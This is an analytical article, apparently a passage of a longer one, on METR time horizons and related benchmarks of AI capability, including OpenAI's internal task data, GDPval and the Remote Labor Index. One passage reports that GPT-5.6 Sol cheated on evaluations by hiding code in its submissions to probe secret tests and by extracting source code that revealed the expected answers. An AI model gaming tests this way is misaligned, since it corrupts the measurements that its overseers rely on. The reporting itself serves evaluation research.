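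The other differences mostly reflect the starting date. Well before the enlarged suite was released, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the new tasks. But estimates for shorter periods rest on fewer models. When METR (2026) introduced the enlarged suite, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that release, puts the recent trend at a tenfold rise each year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error takes up a large share of developers' computing power and can no longer expand as quickly.

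Forecasts depend a good deal on which trend is used. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, nearly four doublings beyond Opus 4.6's 12 hours. A model would reach 167 hours in January 2027 if the doubling time is 89 days, or in April 2028 if it is 207 days.

All these trends also assume that each doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length were for machines. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily at other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was at the lower end of this flat range, and that of o1, released in December 2024, was about 40 minutes, just past the upper end. Some of the rise from GPT-4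 to o1 therefore took little added ability, but the flat range can't explain the rise since then.

### Why the measurement reached its limit

METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the 50 per cent point. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite has 228 tasks, but only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

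Writing longer tasks is expensive because people have to do them first. If METR wants three successful human times for a 40-hour task and half of all attempts fail, it needs about six attempts, or up to 240 hours of skilled work. Ten such tasks would take up to about 2,400 hours, nearly as much as the 2,529 hours of human work that went into the whole original suite.

A second problem emerged in June 2026, when METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon is longer if such runs count as successes than if they count as failures. The Decoder reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours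 depending on how the runs were counted, and that METR didn't consider any of the figures reliable.

The two ends of that range are four and a half doublings apart, or more than a year of progress even at 89 days per doubling. The range is wide partly because few of the tasks are long. If a model succeeded on a handful of the long ones by cheating, reclassifying those runs removes most of the evidence about the limit of its ability. Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for measuring legitimate work, but it may underestimate what the model could do, since a run with cheating doesn't show whether a legitimate attempt would have worked.

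METR has since moved away from relying on one number. In September 2026, it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five separate tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of philosophical arguments to evaluate (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, was a larger update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse where success takes judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, but they rated newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly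 below the bar" a year earlier, an improvement that cannot be expressed in hours.

### How often people fail the same tasks

A longer horizon means that machines complete more of the tasks that skilled people can do, so the gap on those tasks is narrowing. It doesn't show how much of the gap is left, because no particular horizon counts as the human level. People often failed the tasks, so their horizon isn't unlimited, even though a person set the length of each task by finishing it.

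| Tasks | Human attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, up to 30 seconds | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| Longer tasks, from 1 minute to 30 hours | 558 | 286 (51%) |

The people METR paid to attempt the tasks were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended leading universities. By success rate, a model that completes half of the longer tasks is about level with them. The comparison is rough, because some of these people may have given up on tasks they could have finished, and a model gets several attempts at each task. But it suggests that the horizon at which machines match these professionals is much shorter than the longest task in the suite. To find that horizon, METR would have to fit the same curve to people's successes and failures as it fits to models'.

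Leaving out the failures also makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people finish a task in an hour and five others give up after four hours. METR's method rates it as a one-hour task, although a typical professional would need longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. They could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which would make those tasks appear too short. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

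The result depends even more on how well people know the job. METR's contractors are new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave them real problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held for longer work, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes for someone who already knew the project. Most adults can't program and would fail nearly all the longer tasks however much time they had.

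METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method outside software, to areas including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

### The same models on real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, uses the company's own records to estimate how often AI agents completed its researchers' real work tasks without help.

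| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The 50 per cent horizon was therefore probably only a little over two hours even in October, far below the 16 hours that Mythos Preview reached on METR's tasks in the spring.

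Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from such data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. Naam calculates the 80 per cent horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a horizon 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. Naam finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

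Much of the 33-fold difference may come from the choice of people, because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects and METR's contractors didn't. Dividing 33 by METR's ratio, which ranges from 5 to 18, leaves a factor of about two to seven for everything else, including vague instructions, faulty tools and goals that no program can check. The remaining difference is still large, and it matters to anyone who takes a 16-hour horizon to mean two days of an experienced employee's work.

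The slow growth also needs a qualification. Fitting METR's curve to the four percentages in the table gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are very rough because there are only two points for each date, but they show how both sides could be right, since agents got better at long tasks much faster than they became dependable on short ones.

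### Pricing the work

Money can also serve as a unit, with parity at the budget where a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this budget, which METR calls the "expenditure horizon". The AI system is better value for smaller budgets and the person for larger ones.

METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models each received up to $10,000 to improve on an already fast version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an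 AI model. The contest is also a single task on which volunteers had already found the easy improvements.

Two larger comparisons with paid work appeared in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks that professionals, with an average of 14 years' experience, drew from their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation judge whether a person's work or a machine's is better, without knowing which is which. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

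| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations | Animation, architecture, product design, games, audio |
| Measure | Comparisons the machine wins or ties | Projects a client would accept |
| Best result in autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

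In results published within weeks of each other, machines came almost level with professionals on GDPval but fell far short of them on the Remote Labor Index. Projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks, and many need software for drawing, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than text. GDPval tasks are self-contained requests with the relevant files supplied, and the output is mostly documents.

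The scoring widens the difference. A slightly weaker report can still win some of its comparisons, because judges have different tastes, and in OpenAI's study two experts agreed only 71 per cent of the time. A client can't use a building design with a missing floor plan, however good the other drawings are. If a project has ten parts, the client needs all of them, and the machine independently gets each one right 69 per cent of the time, it would complete only about 2.5 per cent of such projects. A machine could therefore do most of the work acceptably and still get the low score, though many of the actual failures were cruder, including corrupted files and videos that stopped after a few seconds.

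On GDPval, a machine exactly as good as the professionals would win or tie more than 50 per cent of comparisons, because ties count in its favour. If a fifth were ties, for example, it would score 60 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 was behind the professionals by this measure. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4. A machine that was merely level would need ties in two thirds of comparisons to score that high, so GPT-5.4 was probably ahead on these tasks, at least in the judgement of people who compared finished documents and didn't bear the consequences of errors. The Remote Labor Index's 2.5 per cent is for agents from 2025, so it can't fairly be compared with GPT-5.4's score.

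The freelancers' standard in the Remote Labor Index is also higher than it looks, because the index includes only projects that ended with work a client had paid for. People therefore score 100 per cent by design, and the comparison excludes freelancers who missed the deadline or lost the client.
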